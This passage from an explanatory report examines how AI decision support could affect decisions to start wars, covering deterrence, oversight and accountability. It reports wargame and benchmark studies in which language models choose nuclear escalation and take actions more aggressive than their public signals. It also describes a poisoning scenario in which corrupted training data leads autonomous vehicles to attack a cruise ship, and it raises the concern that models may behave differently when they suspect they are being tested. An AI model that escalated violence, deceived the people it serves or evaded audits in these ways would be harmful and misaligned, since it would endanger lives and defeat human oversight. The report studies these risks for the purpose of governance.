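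The survey provides little direct evidence about decisions to start a war. Its scenario begins after the fighting has started, and the technology it describes could be a drone on a strike mission or a communications relay. Lushenko argues that officers weigh similar considerations at every level of war, but suggests that researchers who disagree could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. He also acknowledges that the survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

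The sample was small, with nearly 100 usable responses. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes it as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. He also reports a follow-up in November 2023 with nearly 500 officer cadets at other American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept inaccurate technology if it contributed a lot to the mission.

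This is consistent with the West Point results, because those cadets did better than civilians in a test of behaviour, while Lushenko compared what cadets and senior officers said. But it is a reason not to assume that growing up with AI makes people cautious about it. A staff's average level of trust could look reasonable even if its young officers accept a model's forecast too readily and its general dismisses it.

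### When good advice looks wrong

Calibration is hardest when an AI's choices are most original. *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, by the philosopher Thomas Simpson, illustrates this with the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. The move shocked expert commentators, one of whom later said that people considered such a move simply bad, but it turned out to be decisive.

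Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects to see it in military decision-support systems. If a commander follows only the recommendations that seem sensible, the system adds little to what her staff would have proposed anyway. If she follows a strange one, she takes a risk she cannot properly assess. Rejecting it is easier to defend afterwards, because she can appeal to accepted military wisdom, but she may lose the advantage her government bought the system for.

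The analogy with Go is weaker for a decision on war than for a battle. A later version of AlphaGo learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself, with fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear winner. A government cannot practise starting wars in this way, and a decision on war has no single obvious goal. AlphaGo's designers made it maximise the chance of winning, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a large one. Simpson notes that this choice matters little in Go but could matter a great deal in real life. A system that maximised the chance of military victory might recommend a war that a leader would regret even after winning it.

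A strange recommendation could therefore be brilliant, mistaken or a correct answer to the wrong question. In Go, the rest of the game showed which it was. An adviser can separately check the evidence and assumptions behind a recommendation, much as Petrov looked to the radar. This is more useful than asking whether the recommendation feels right, and the adviser does not need to understand every calculation inside the model to do it.

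### From experiments to a leader in a crisis

None of these experiments put political leaders in charge of a decision to use force. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of ordinary citizens partly by arguing that relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. That makes their results more relevant to the analyst who first sees an alarm than to the president who hears about it later. The analyst's task is also similar to the experimental one because time is short and there are few possible answers, one of which is correct.

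A president's decision differs in almost all these respects. It may take days, involve a dozen advisers and have no answer that everyone would accept as correct, even afterwards. The percentages from West Point are therefore poor estimates of how often a president would follow a mistaken forecast. The general pattern is more likely to carry over, because people can make both kinds of mistake whenever they have to decide whether to take advice.

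A group could correct these mistakes or make them worse. One adviser may notice a fault that the others missed, but people also defer to rank and to whoever speaks first. If an intelligence chief presents a model's forecast as the agency's own view, a minister who questions the forecast must also challenge a colleague. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, which could also test what happens when official procedures call for more trust in an AI system than its accuracy justifies. Such experiments would come closer to measuring institutional automation bias than tests of individuals do.

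RUSI's *Trust in AI* argues that trust at the level of the whole organisation is the hardest kind and perhaps the most important. A president who has never used a model cannot have well-calibrated trust in it, but may have good reasons to trust the agency that tested it. Those reasons disappear if the agency has stopped testing or has only repeated the supplier's claims.

Current language models may also affect trust in ways that the aircraft experiment could not measure, because its advice was only a simple identification. A chatbot can argue for its answer, respond to objections and apologise. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake such fluency for careful moral and political judgement and defer to it. They emphasise that language models are not designed to seek the truth. This understates what current models can do, since the best ones now solve difficult mathematics problems.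 The worry still applies, because a model's success at mathematics would impress most leaders but would be very little evidence of whether it understood a foreign government's intentions.

Leaders could better judge how far to trust a model if they saw how often it had been right about similar questions. For troop movements or fuel deliveries, a ministry could collect hundreds of forecasts a year and compare them with what happened. Forecasts of war would take far longer to check. If a model gave a 10% chance of war in each of five crises and none led to war, its record would look perfect, but five crises would be too few to show whether 10% was a better estimate than 1% or 20%.

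## Can anyone predict how such an organisation will act in a crisis?

A ministry can check its software's forecasts against events and still not know how the whole organisation will behave in a crisis. Three groups need to predict this behaviour. Engineers and analysts have to predict what their AI systems will produce when a rival moves troops or a sensor fails. Leaders have to predict what their government will do with that output, so that an order for a small precaution does not lead to a larger action than they intended. An adversary has to predict the government's response before deciding whether to attack.

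Some people may be able to predict an organisation's behaviour when others cannot. An engineer may know exactly how an underwater drone reacts to sonar while the minister does not know that the drone is at sea. An adversary could predict some of an organisation's behaviour better than its own leaders can. If a ministry relies on a commercial language model, a foreign intelligence service may be able to describe a crisis to the same model a thousand times and count how often it gives each answer. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, warn that dependence on a few suppliers gives other governments a small set of weaknesses to exploit, and that several ministries or allies could make the same mistake at once.

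### Why deterrence depends on the adversary's prediction

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from an action, such as an attack, by convincing it that the action would fail or leave it worse off. Nikita Lalwani explains in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that deterrence depends on what the adversary believes. A government with a thousand missiles will not deter an adversary that thinks the government will never use them.

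The adversary must also expect to be safe if it holds back. In a simple model, it will refrain from attacking when

(p − q) × L > G

where p is its estimate of the chance that the other side will strike it if it attacks, q is its estimate of the chance that the other side will strike it anyway, L is the harm a strike would do, and G is what it hopes to gain by attacking. Suppose L is 100 and G is 20. If p is 90% and q is 1%, the left side is 89 and the adversary is better off waiting. Now suppose it comes to believe that the other side's warning software is 75% likely to mistake its military exercise for an attack and trigger a strike. The left side falls to 15, and attacking looks better, although neither side's weapons or aims have changed.

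Automation could raise both probabilities. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control over whether the threats are carried out. That raises p, but less control also raises q by making it harder to stop a response to a false alarm.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, points out that people will also have to deter machines, and machines will have to deter one another. A threat can work on a leader who is afraid of losing a city, but it works on an automated system only if the designers anticipated that kind of threat and gave the system a suitable response.

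### RAND's wargame and the first language-model studies

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report that Osoba co-wrote, describes an early wargame about these problems. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The report also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

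This was one exploratory game, so it shows how such escalation could happen but not how likely it is. It also reveals a problem with using autonomy as a signal, because a rival who learns that a fleet has switched to autonomous operation may see either a warning to stay away or a sign that an attack is coming.

Researchers began testing language models in similar games a few years later. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, make decisions for invented nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed a statistically significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally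 took violent or nuclear action.

Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models also did not account realistically for differences between opponents. The models in these studies are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of what to test for than of how current software behaves.

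### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

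At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited use on the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

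The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice, though one of those choices was already a large nuclear campaign.

GPT-5.2 was especially hard to predict because its behaviour changed when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Twice, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's past behaviour to predict restraint on the turn when GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. An adversary that had studied GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without a deadline would also have wrongly expected restraint.

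Claude was hard to predict for a different reason. In minor confrontations, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At the middle levels of escalation, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled, and at the highest levels 60% were. Its opponents had access to this record but did not adapt to it. Being predictable did not always help a model either. Opponents predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, so the prospect of a response did not deter them from escalating.

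Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

Some of this aggression probably came from the rules. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. In some scenarios, models were also told that their opportunity might not come again. High rates of nuclear use may therefore partly reflect competent play.

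The effect of deadlines is more informative, because the scoring was the same with and without them. But the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rates precisely, and newer models have replaced the three tested.

### Whether the same question gets the same answer

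*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested how stable such choices are. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

About half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up under 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

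The two studies measured different things, so their results can't be compared directly, even though this one looks far more restrained than Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers about many crises, most of which gave no strong reason to use nuclear weapons. Payne recorded whether a model crossed a given threshold at any point in a game of up to 40 turns. If each turn were independent, a model that used a nuclear weapon on 2% of turns would use one at least once in about 55% of 40-turn games (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

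The models often contradicted themselves when they answered the same escalation prompt again:

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

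Across all eight models, all five answers matched on 43% of prompts. This is less erratic than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row on only about 44% of prompts (0.85⁵). But such a model would also give at least four matching answers on about 84% of prompts, and the real figure was 67%. The instability therefore varied between prompts, and on some of them no answer was clearly the most common.

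The method contributed to the variation, because the researchers used a setting that allows a model's answers to vary and shuffled the options each time. A ministry could choose a setting that makes the answers more repeatable, but this would only hide how close the model was to recommending something else. Staff who ask once, as most people do, would not learn that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

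A model that gives consistent answers is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording of the question. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference could be accurate, because states have different nuclear policies. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The rate of recommending nuclear threats or use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM when the question included added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised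 the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The aide who words the question can therefore influence the advice without meaning to.

The language a model reasons in may also affect what it recommends. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts. They also had no human answers for comparison, so they could not tell whether experts would have been more consistent.

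### How models compare with human teams

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' choices with those of business students in four simulations run by American universities. Three of the simulations were about international tensions and one was about a wildfire. The models received the same background material and lists of actions as the students. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the student team between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 closest to the students. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%.

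Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models' choices were therefore roughly as useful as random guessing for predicting the students' choices. The models were not necessarily wrong, since nobody established which action was best. There also seems to have been only one student team for each role, so the study provides no measure of how often two human teams would have agreed with each other.

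The models and the students both chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' explanations still emphasised cooperation, stability and reducing risk. An official who read only the explanations might not notice how much more severe the recommended actions had become.

These studies help answer the engineer's question more than the leader's. In most of them, a model makes the decision alone or recommends one action from a fixed list. A real staff can ask for more intelligence, consult an ally, telephone the adversary or wait until morning. If a model recommends nuclear threats in 23% of its answers, a government using it does not necessarily have a 23% chance of making one. Advisers might reject the idea immediately, or they might take it more seriously because it appeared on the software's list. None of these experiments tested this by placing a model inside a working staff.

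Simulations can still reveal possibilities that planners have missed. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* observes that nuclear theory rests on few historical crises and limited wargames, and that AI can explore many more scenarios. This is a good reason to run thousands of games, as long as nobody treats the share that end in war as a forecast.

### When rival systems meet

Even a state that understood its own system perfectly could be surprised by how that system interacted with someone else's. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who contributed to Erskine's report, identifies three sources of error when AI helps to start a use of force: poor training, data poisoned by an enemy, and unintended interactions between two systems. Deeks illustrates them with armed underwater vehicles that can defend a state without a human decision.

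In the case of the flawed system, two foreign warships pass peacefully through a state's territorial waters. The vehicles misread this as an imminent attack and sink the ships. The cause might be too little training data, weak testing or an overly sensitive threat threshold, and the developers may never find out which.

In the poisoning scenario, a hostile state corrupts the training data so that the vehicles will see threats where there are none. The vehicles then mistake a third country's cruise ship, carrying 1,000 passengers, for a naval vessel about to attack. They fire on the ship and on a naval operations centre in that country. The saboteur knew that the vehicles might fire at something harmless but could not choose the target, so nobody could have predicted the outcome in this case.

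The competitive case needs neither a fault nor an enemy plot. Two states have trained their vehicles separately, and the vehicles meet just outside one state's territorial waters:

1. State A's vehicles approach and use active sonar, which sends out sound, to learn more about State B's vehicles.
2. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, as their training requires.
3. State A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots.
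4. State B's vehicles treat any shot in their direction as an attack, and sink State A's vehicles with missiles.

Each response follows from a rule that might have seemed reasonable to the people who approved it. A human captain might have recognised the warning shot as a request to leave, but State B's vehicles had no category for such a request. Testing either fleet against crewed ships could have missed the problem. If each side had ten possible responses at every step, a four-step exchange could unfold in 10,000 ways, and each state would know the rules behind only half of the moves.

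People would decide what to do next, and their decision would also be hard to predict. Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. State A could not easily tell whether a person had ordered the sinking of its vehicles or a rule had triggered it. State B might struggle to prove that nobody had given the order, particularly if the proof would reveal how its own vehicles worked.

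Deeks recommends that close allies test their AI systems against one another, in both friendly and hostile roles. These tests would reveal some dangerous combinations of systems, but the rivals a state most needs to test against would not take part. A state can build imitations of a rival's vehicles, but their accuracy will depend on intelligence about software that the rival may update at any time.

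### Why testing cannot settle the question

Wars are too rare to provide much of a test. Suppose a ministry wants to be 95% confident that its software will recommend an unjustified attack in fewer than one crisis in 1,000. The software would have to get through about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, because if the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of it doing so would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. No state has had 3,000 comparable crises. Simulations can provide that many trials, but they cannot establish that the software would behave the same way in a real crisis.

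It is also unclear what counts as a failure. Pozniak and Sania point out that governments pursue several aims at once, hide their intentions and never see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. They also cannot use a real crisis as a trial run.

Public research on the problem is scarce. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers and other records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven of those used games such as *Diplomacy*. Governments may have better secret tests, but outside researchers and adversaries cannot learn from them.

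Pozniak and Sania would test narrower tasks instead. An evaluator can check whether a warning cites its evidence correctly, whether a list of options includes some that do not escalate, and whether a staff does better with the software than without it. Such tests would help engineers predict how individual components will behave, but would reveal less about the whole organisation, because tight coupling and emergent behaviour can produce failures even when every component has passed its tests.

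A model may also suspect that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on whether people can audit models before deployment and monitor them afterwards.

A good audit result is weaker evidence if the model might act differently when it classifies a situation as real. A model could also misclassify a real crisis as an exercise and recommend something reckless, because war scenarios are common in tests but very rare in real requests.

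### Would AI make a crisis more or less stable?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make war between their owners unlikely, because leaders can easily calculate how much they would lose. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that AI weakens this restraint because it leaves leaders less time to decide, and they may not understand how it reached a recommendation. AI also learns from an incomplete record, since states may have kept some nuclear near-misses secret. Software trained on the known cases could be badly wrong without any sign that something was missing.

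Zatsepina adds that states do not agree on what deterrence is. Russian doctrine treats "strategic deterrence" as a continuous activity in peace and war, using both military and non-military measures. Western thinking relies more on shared norms and economic penalties. Even without malfunctioning, software built on Western assumptions might therefore classify a Russian warning as preparation for war. Zatsepina calls the result inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but the other sees more aggression than the first intended.

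Her evidence comes from military doctrine, official statements and other scholars' work, and she makes no claim about how Russia actually uses AI in nuclear decisions. She therefore identifies a danger but does not show how large it is.

Benjamin Zala's brief in Erskine's report links the danger to the growing ability of non-nuclear weapons, such as precision missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons, to threaten nuclear arsenals. A state that fears an enemy could destroy most of its nuclear missiles in this way has a reason to launch them before they are lost. An AI-assisted warning could make that fear urgent, even if it came from an ally with no nuclear weapons. But Zala also thinks AI could reduce the pressure to launch early, because better detection of unusual patterns could make a state more confident that enough of its forces would survive an attack for it to wait safely.

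James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, is more pessimistic. He argues that decision-support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related fear of "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. The competitive underwater vehicles show how such a war might start. Johnson's argument applies less well to software that leaves people in charge and gives them more time to think.

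Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful, because they think AI could help leaders recognise an adversary's fear and their own part in causing it. They call this awareness "security dilemma sensibility". In the simple deterrence model above, a leader who noticed that the adversary expected an attack could try to lower q, for instance by cancelling an exercise.

Payne's games offer some evidence that a language model can recognise when a crisis is escalating dangerously. In one game, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but still chose a large nuclear campaign because backing down would look weak. A human leader given the same analysis might use it better, but Payne did not test that.

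Zatsepina objects that the stabilising uses of AI depend on transparent software, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rival states rarely have. This objection is stronger against jointly run systems than against Wheeler and Holmes's idea, because a government can study its adversary's fears without the adversary's cooperation. The government may still be deceived, because a state preparing an attack has good reason to appear frightened.

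AI is also unlikely to determine the outcome alone. Another RAND study, written for the US Air Force, found that individual technologies usually enable deterrence failure but are not its main cause. The risk is greatest when several together worsen older sources of conflict. Two states with a working hotline and no territorial dispute could probably survive a false warning that would be very dangerous for two states already mobilising.

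A leader who recognises an adversary's fear still has to convince the adversary that it is safe. Pulling troops back from a border will help only if the people and software on the other side identify it as a withdrawal. A warning system that detects unusual movement might flag the departing lorries just as it did when they arrived.

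## Who can oversee the decision and answer for it?

If a state goes to war because of a mistaken forecast, people will ask who should have caught the mistake and who must answer for it. Oversight means that people other than the decision makers examine the decision, before or after it takes effect. Accountability means that the decision makers must explain themselves to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court or the voters. Both depend on information, and AI changes what information exists and who can understand it.

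### Who checks a decision on war

Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 involved most of the usual overseers. On 7 March the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, gave Prime Minister Tony Blair 13 pages of legal advice, warning that a court might well conclude that an invasion required a further decision by the UN Security Council. Members of Parliament voted for war on 18 March, by 412 to 149, after seeing only a short statement of the legal case that left out that warning. An English court had already declined to rule on whether existing UN resolutions permitted an invasion. The public had protested in large numbers, but had seen only the intelligence that the government chose to publish.

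These overseers have different jobs and need different information:

| Overseer | Main question | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers and policy officials | Is force lawful, and would it achieve its purpose? | Evidence of the threat, its weaknesses and the alternatives |
| Inspectors | Did the agencies follow their rules? | Logs, test results, contracts and staff |
| Legislature | Should the country fight? | A fair summary of the evidence and legal advice |
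| Courts | Did anyone break the law? | Proof of what each person knew and did |
| Later inquiries | How did the decision come about? | Complete, dated records and witnesses |
| The public | Was the war justified? | Reasons that people can understand and compare with known facts |

Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has already begun to examine AI, in a review of the country's intelligence agencies that Sarah Logan discusses in a brief for Erskine's report. Many of the agencies were setting up AI governance boards and were aware that training data can be biased. Logan wants them to discuss accuracy as well, because she regards well-informed scepticism as part of using AI ethically. Checking only that a board exists would not show an inspector whether an agency's forecasts are accurate.

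### What the Chilcot inquiry could reconstruct

The most thorough examination of the Iraq decision began years later, in 2009, when the British government set up an inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant. Its members examined about 150,000 documents, heard about 150 witnesses and reported in 2016. They published a note from July 2002 in which Blair told President George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". They also compared intelligence reports with public statements and found that ministers had described the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty.

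Officials took minutes at only some of the important meetings. In March 2003 Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches of its UN obligations. Blair's office replied that this was his view, but the inquiry could not establish what specific grounds he had for it. Human judgement can therefore be opaque too, but the inquiry could at least question Blair in public, which it did twice, and ask his colleagues what he had read and said.

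The inquiry could also trace individual pieces of intelligence. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, concluded that a source on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons had been lying, but did not tell the prime minister's office. The inquiry could discover this because the source's claims were in separate reports, and MI6 knew which ones. If an AI system had combined those reports with thousands of others, someone would have had to work out which of its assessments depended on the source's false claims.

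### Which records would an AI-assisted decision leave?

In a talk in the Australian National University's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*, Logan points out that democracies hold leaders to account for war partly through documents such as records of meetings. The Truman presidential library, for example, has more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. An AI system does not write a memo that reliably explains how it reached its answer.

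An AI system does leave an output, and Erskine and Jenny Davis note in Erskine's longer report that organisations can point to that output as the deciding factor. A file with a forecast of 85% may look more complete than one with a minister's unexplained opinion, but neither gives the reasons behind the judgement.

To reconstruct an AI-assisted decision, an inquiry would need at least:

- the data and documents the model received, with their sources and dates
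- the version of the model and its settings
- the exact question and the full answer, including any warnings
- the names of the people who read, shortened or changed the answer before it reached the leader
- any checks that staff made and any objections they raised.

Khachatryan, writing about the conduct of war, calls for tamper-resistant records of every input and decision, so that people can reconstruct failures. Such records would also be useful for a decision to start a war, when officials may have even more reason to alter them afterwards.

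An inquiry might also want to ask the original model the original question again. It could do so only if the ministry or its supplier had kept that version, and the study by Jensen and colleagues suggests that the model might still give a different answer. The inquiry would learn more by asking a hundred times, which would show whether the answer the leader received was typical.

The volume of AI logs could also be a problem for a later inquiry. If 20 advisers each ask a model 50 questions a day during a 60-day crisis, they will create 60,000 exchanges. Chilcot's team took seven years to produce a report from about 150,000 documents. AI could help an inquiry search the logs, but the inquiry would then have to justify its own reliance on AI.

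### Deeks's "double black box"

Even complete logs help only people who have permission to read them and the knowledge to understand them. Ashley Deeks calls this problem a "double black box", the title of her 2025 book on AI, national security and democratic accountability. The outer box is the secrecy that hides the work of national security agencies from most of the public, and the inner box is the AI itself, because even officials with access may not understand how it produces its results. Erskine and Miller consider the idea directly relevant to decisions on war, which governments necessarily discuss in secret.

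Opacity and secrecy each make the usual remedy for the other less effective. Outside experts can test an opaque commercial model, but not one that is classified and uses classified data. Democracies deal with secrecy by letting a few trusted people, such as inspectors and members of intelligence committees, examine classified activities on the public's behalf, but those people may not know what to ask about a machine-learning model. A supplier's trade secrets can also prevent both groups from examining the model.

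Deeks has suggested that the US Congress regulate the riskiest national security uses of AI much as it regulates covert action. The president has to approve a covert operation in writing and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. A similar rule for AI would make a named person responsible for each high-risk use and give some legislators a chance to object.

Her brief in Erskine's report adds practical measures for a defence department. Contracts should let the department see a system's data sets, training process and limitations. Senior leaders should give clear instructions on whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and under what standards. When an AI error occurs, the department should review it transparently, perhaps following the model of existing reviews of civilian casualties.

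These measures mostly open the inner box to people already inside the outer one. That would be an improvement, since a defence department that does not know a model's limitations cannot explain them to a legislature. But reporting to a committee does not guarantee serious scrutiny, because its members may have little technical help and usually cannot tell voters what worries them.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a stronger check. The law would prohibit certain government uses of AI by default, and Congress would vote on an exception for each proposed deployment after negotiating its terms with the executive. Legislators could therefore block a deployment instead of only receiving a report on it. But they would have to decide whether a new version of a model counted as a new deployment, and suppliers now release new versions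 several times a year. Even after approving a system, they would not know whether its forecast in a particular crisis was right.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Erskine and Miller support a simpler rule for nuclear weapons, that a person always makes the final decision, but do not think it is enough. They fear that a leader could formally remain in the loop but merely endorse AI outputs without being able to understand or effectively audit them.

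Speed is one reason oversight is difficult. If a leader has ten minutes and the briefing depends on 300 model outputs, there are two seconds for each. Leaders have never checked every report themselves, so it matters more whether anyone lower down had time to do it. That person may also be unable to check the outputs because the models are opaque. Deference makes the problem harder to notice, because each person may assume that someone else has checked.

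Erskine and Miller quote two other researchers' view that no single human can understand and oversee a complex AI system. This is probably true, but a group of people may still be able to do it together. No single human understands everything about a nuclear submarine either, and navies manage by dividing the work among people who each understand a part. An AI-assisted decision needs a similar chain of people, who must also have the authority to stop the process.

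Experience with targeting suggests that governments may not provide effective oversight. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that military oversight often satisfies the human-in-the-loop requirement only in name. It attributes this to incentives, geopolitical pressure and politicians' resistance to accountability, as well as automation bias and opacity. A decision to start a war usually allows more time than the approval of a target, so speed should be less of a problem. Political pressure could easily be worse, because an analyst who rejects the case for war may be contradicting a president rather than a commander.

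The human's expertise also matters. Jenny Davis, in a brief for Erskine's report, wants "experts-in-the-loop", such as senior officers and intelligence specialists with basic training in AI. She thinks people with mainly technical skills would be inadequate for a decision on war. In the milk tanker example, a technician could confirm that the model was working normally, but someone who knew the region might remember a large dairy near the border.

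Neil Renic proposes looking for "suffocation points", where people in the decision chain can no longer exercise meaningful control. He includes points where they are no longer inclined to question the software on ethical grounds. Researchers could put officials through the same crisis in virtual reality at several speeds and see at which speeds their decisions get worse. Inspectors could also plant known errors in an exercise. If reviewers approved 15 out of 20 bad forecasts, the ministry would know that its human check was weak, regardless of its written procedures.

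### Would explaining the model settle accountability?

Osoba claims that technical explanations will not solve accountability problems. This can be read as a criticism of current technology, in which case better tools might eventually prove it wrong. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside AI models, can now identify some of the concepts a model is using and describe parts of its internal activity in words. They still cannot fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer. Other tools monitor an AI agent's actions and flag suspicious ones. Many models also write out their reasoning, but this may leave out what determined the answer.

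If these tools worked perfectly, an inquiry into a mistaken war could learn that the model's 85% forecast came mainly from the tanker counts, and that without them the forecast would have been 30%. This would help engineers correct the model and help the inquiry distinguish a fault that a reasonable test would have found from one that nobody could have expected.

The inquiry would still not know who decided that the model was ready to use, whether an analyst had raised doubts, or why the leader thought an 85% chance of attack justified striking first. Examining the model cannot answer these questions, because they are about people. Osoba's claim therefore holds even if the model is perfectly interpretable. Technical explanations are still useful, because it is hard to judge whether someone was careless without knowing what went wrong.

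Deeks has described a type of explanation that covers what a model's designers intended, what data they used and how they tested the result, rather than how the model works internally. This may reveal little about an individual forecast, but it is often more useful for accountability because it concerns choices that people made and can defend.

Democratic legitimacy also depends on reasons that people can judge. Erskine and Miller observe that other states and a country's own citizens expect a government to justify going to war. If a government's main reason for war is a forecast it cannot explain, it may be unable to defend the war adequately or even understand its own decision. The war may also look less legitimate if the forecast came from outside companies whose systems the state does not fully control.

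Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University, who also contributed to Erskine's report, warns against letting technical transparency replace social and political transparency. A government could publish a model's test results while hiding that its intelligence chief disagreed with the forecast, even though most voters would learn more from the disagreement.

### The responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. A responsibility gap exists when no person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome that a machine helped to cause. In the tanker example, the labellers, the company, the newspaper and the leader each contributed to the mistake, but perhaps none of them did enough wrong to deserve blame for a war.

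*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap comes down to one of two older problems. One is the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little, and the other is whether a group can be responsible as a group. Many people contributed to government decisions long before AI. Simpson nevertheless thinks that AI can leave gaps in blameworthiness even with a human in the loop. If a commander accepts a strange but possibly brilliant recommendation and it fails, it may be unclear how much to blame her.

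Blaming the machine would not help, although Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will find it tempting. Blaming the whole organisation has a difficulty of its own, which the Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* illustrates with a dog that dirties a carpet. The owner may be annoyed but does not think the dog morally guilty, because it has no grasp of morality. If AI agents take over many of the roles in an organisation, it may no longer be obvious that the organisation has such a grasp either. (Whether the state is liable under international law is a separate question.)

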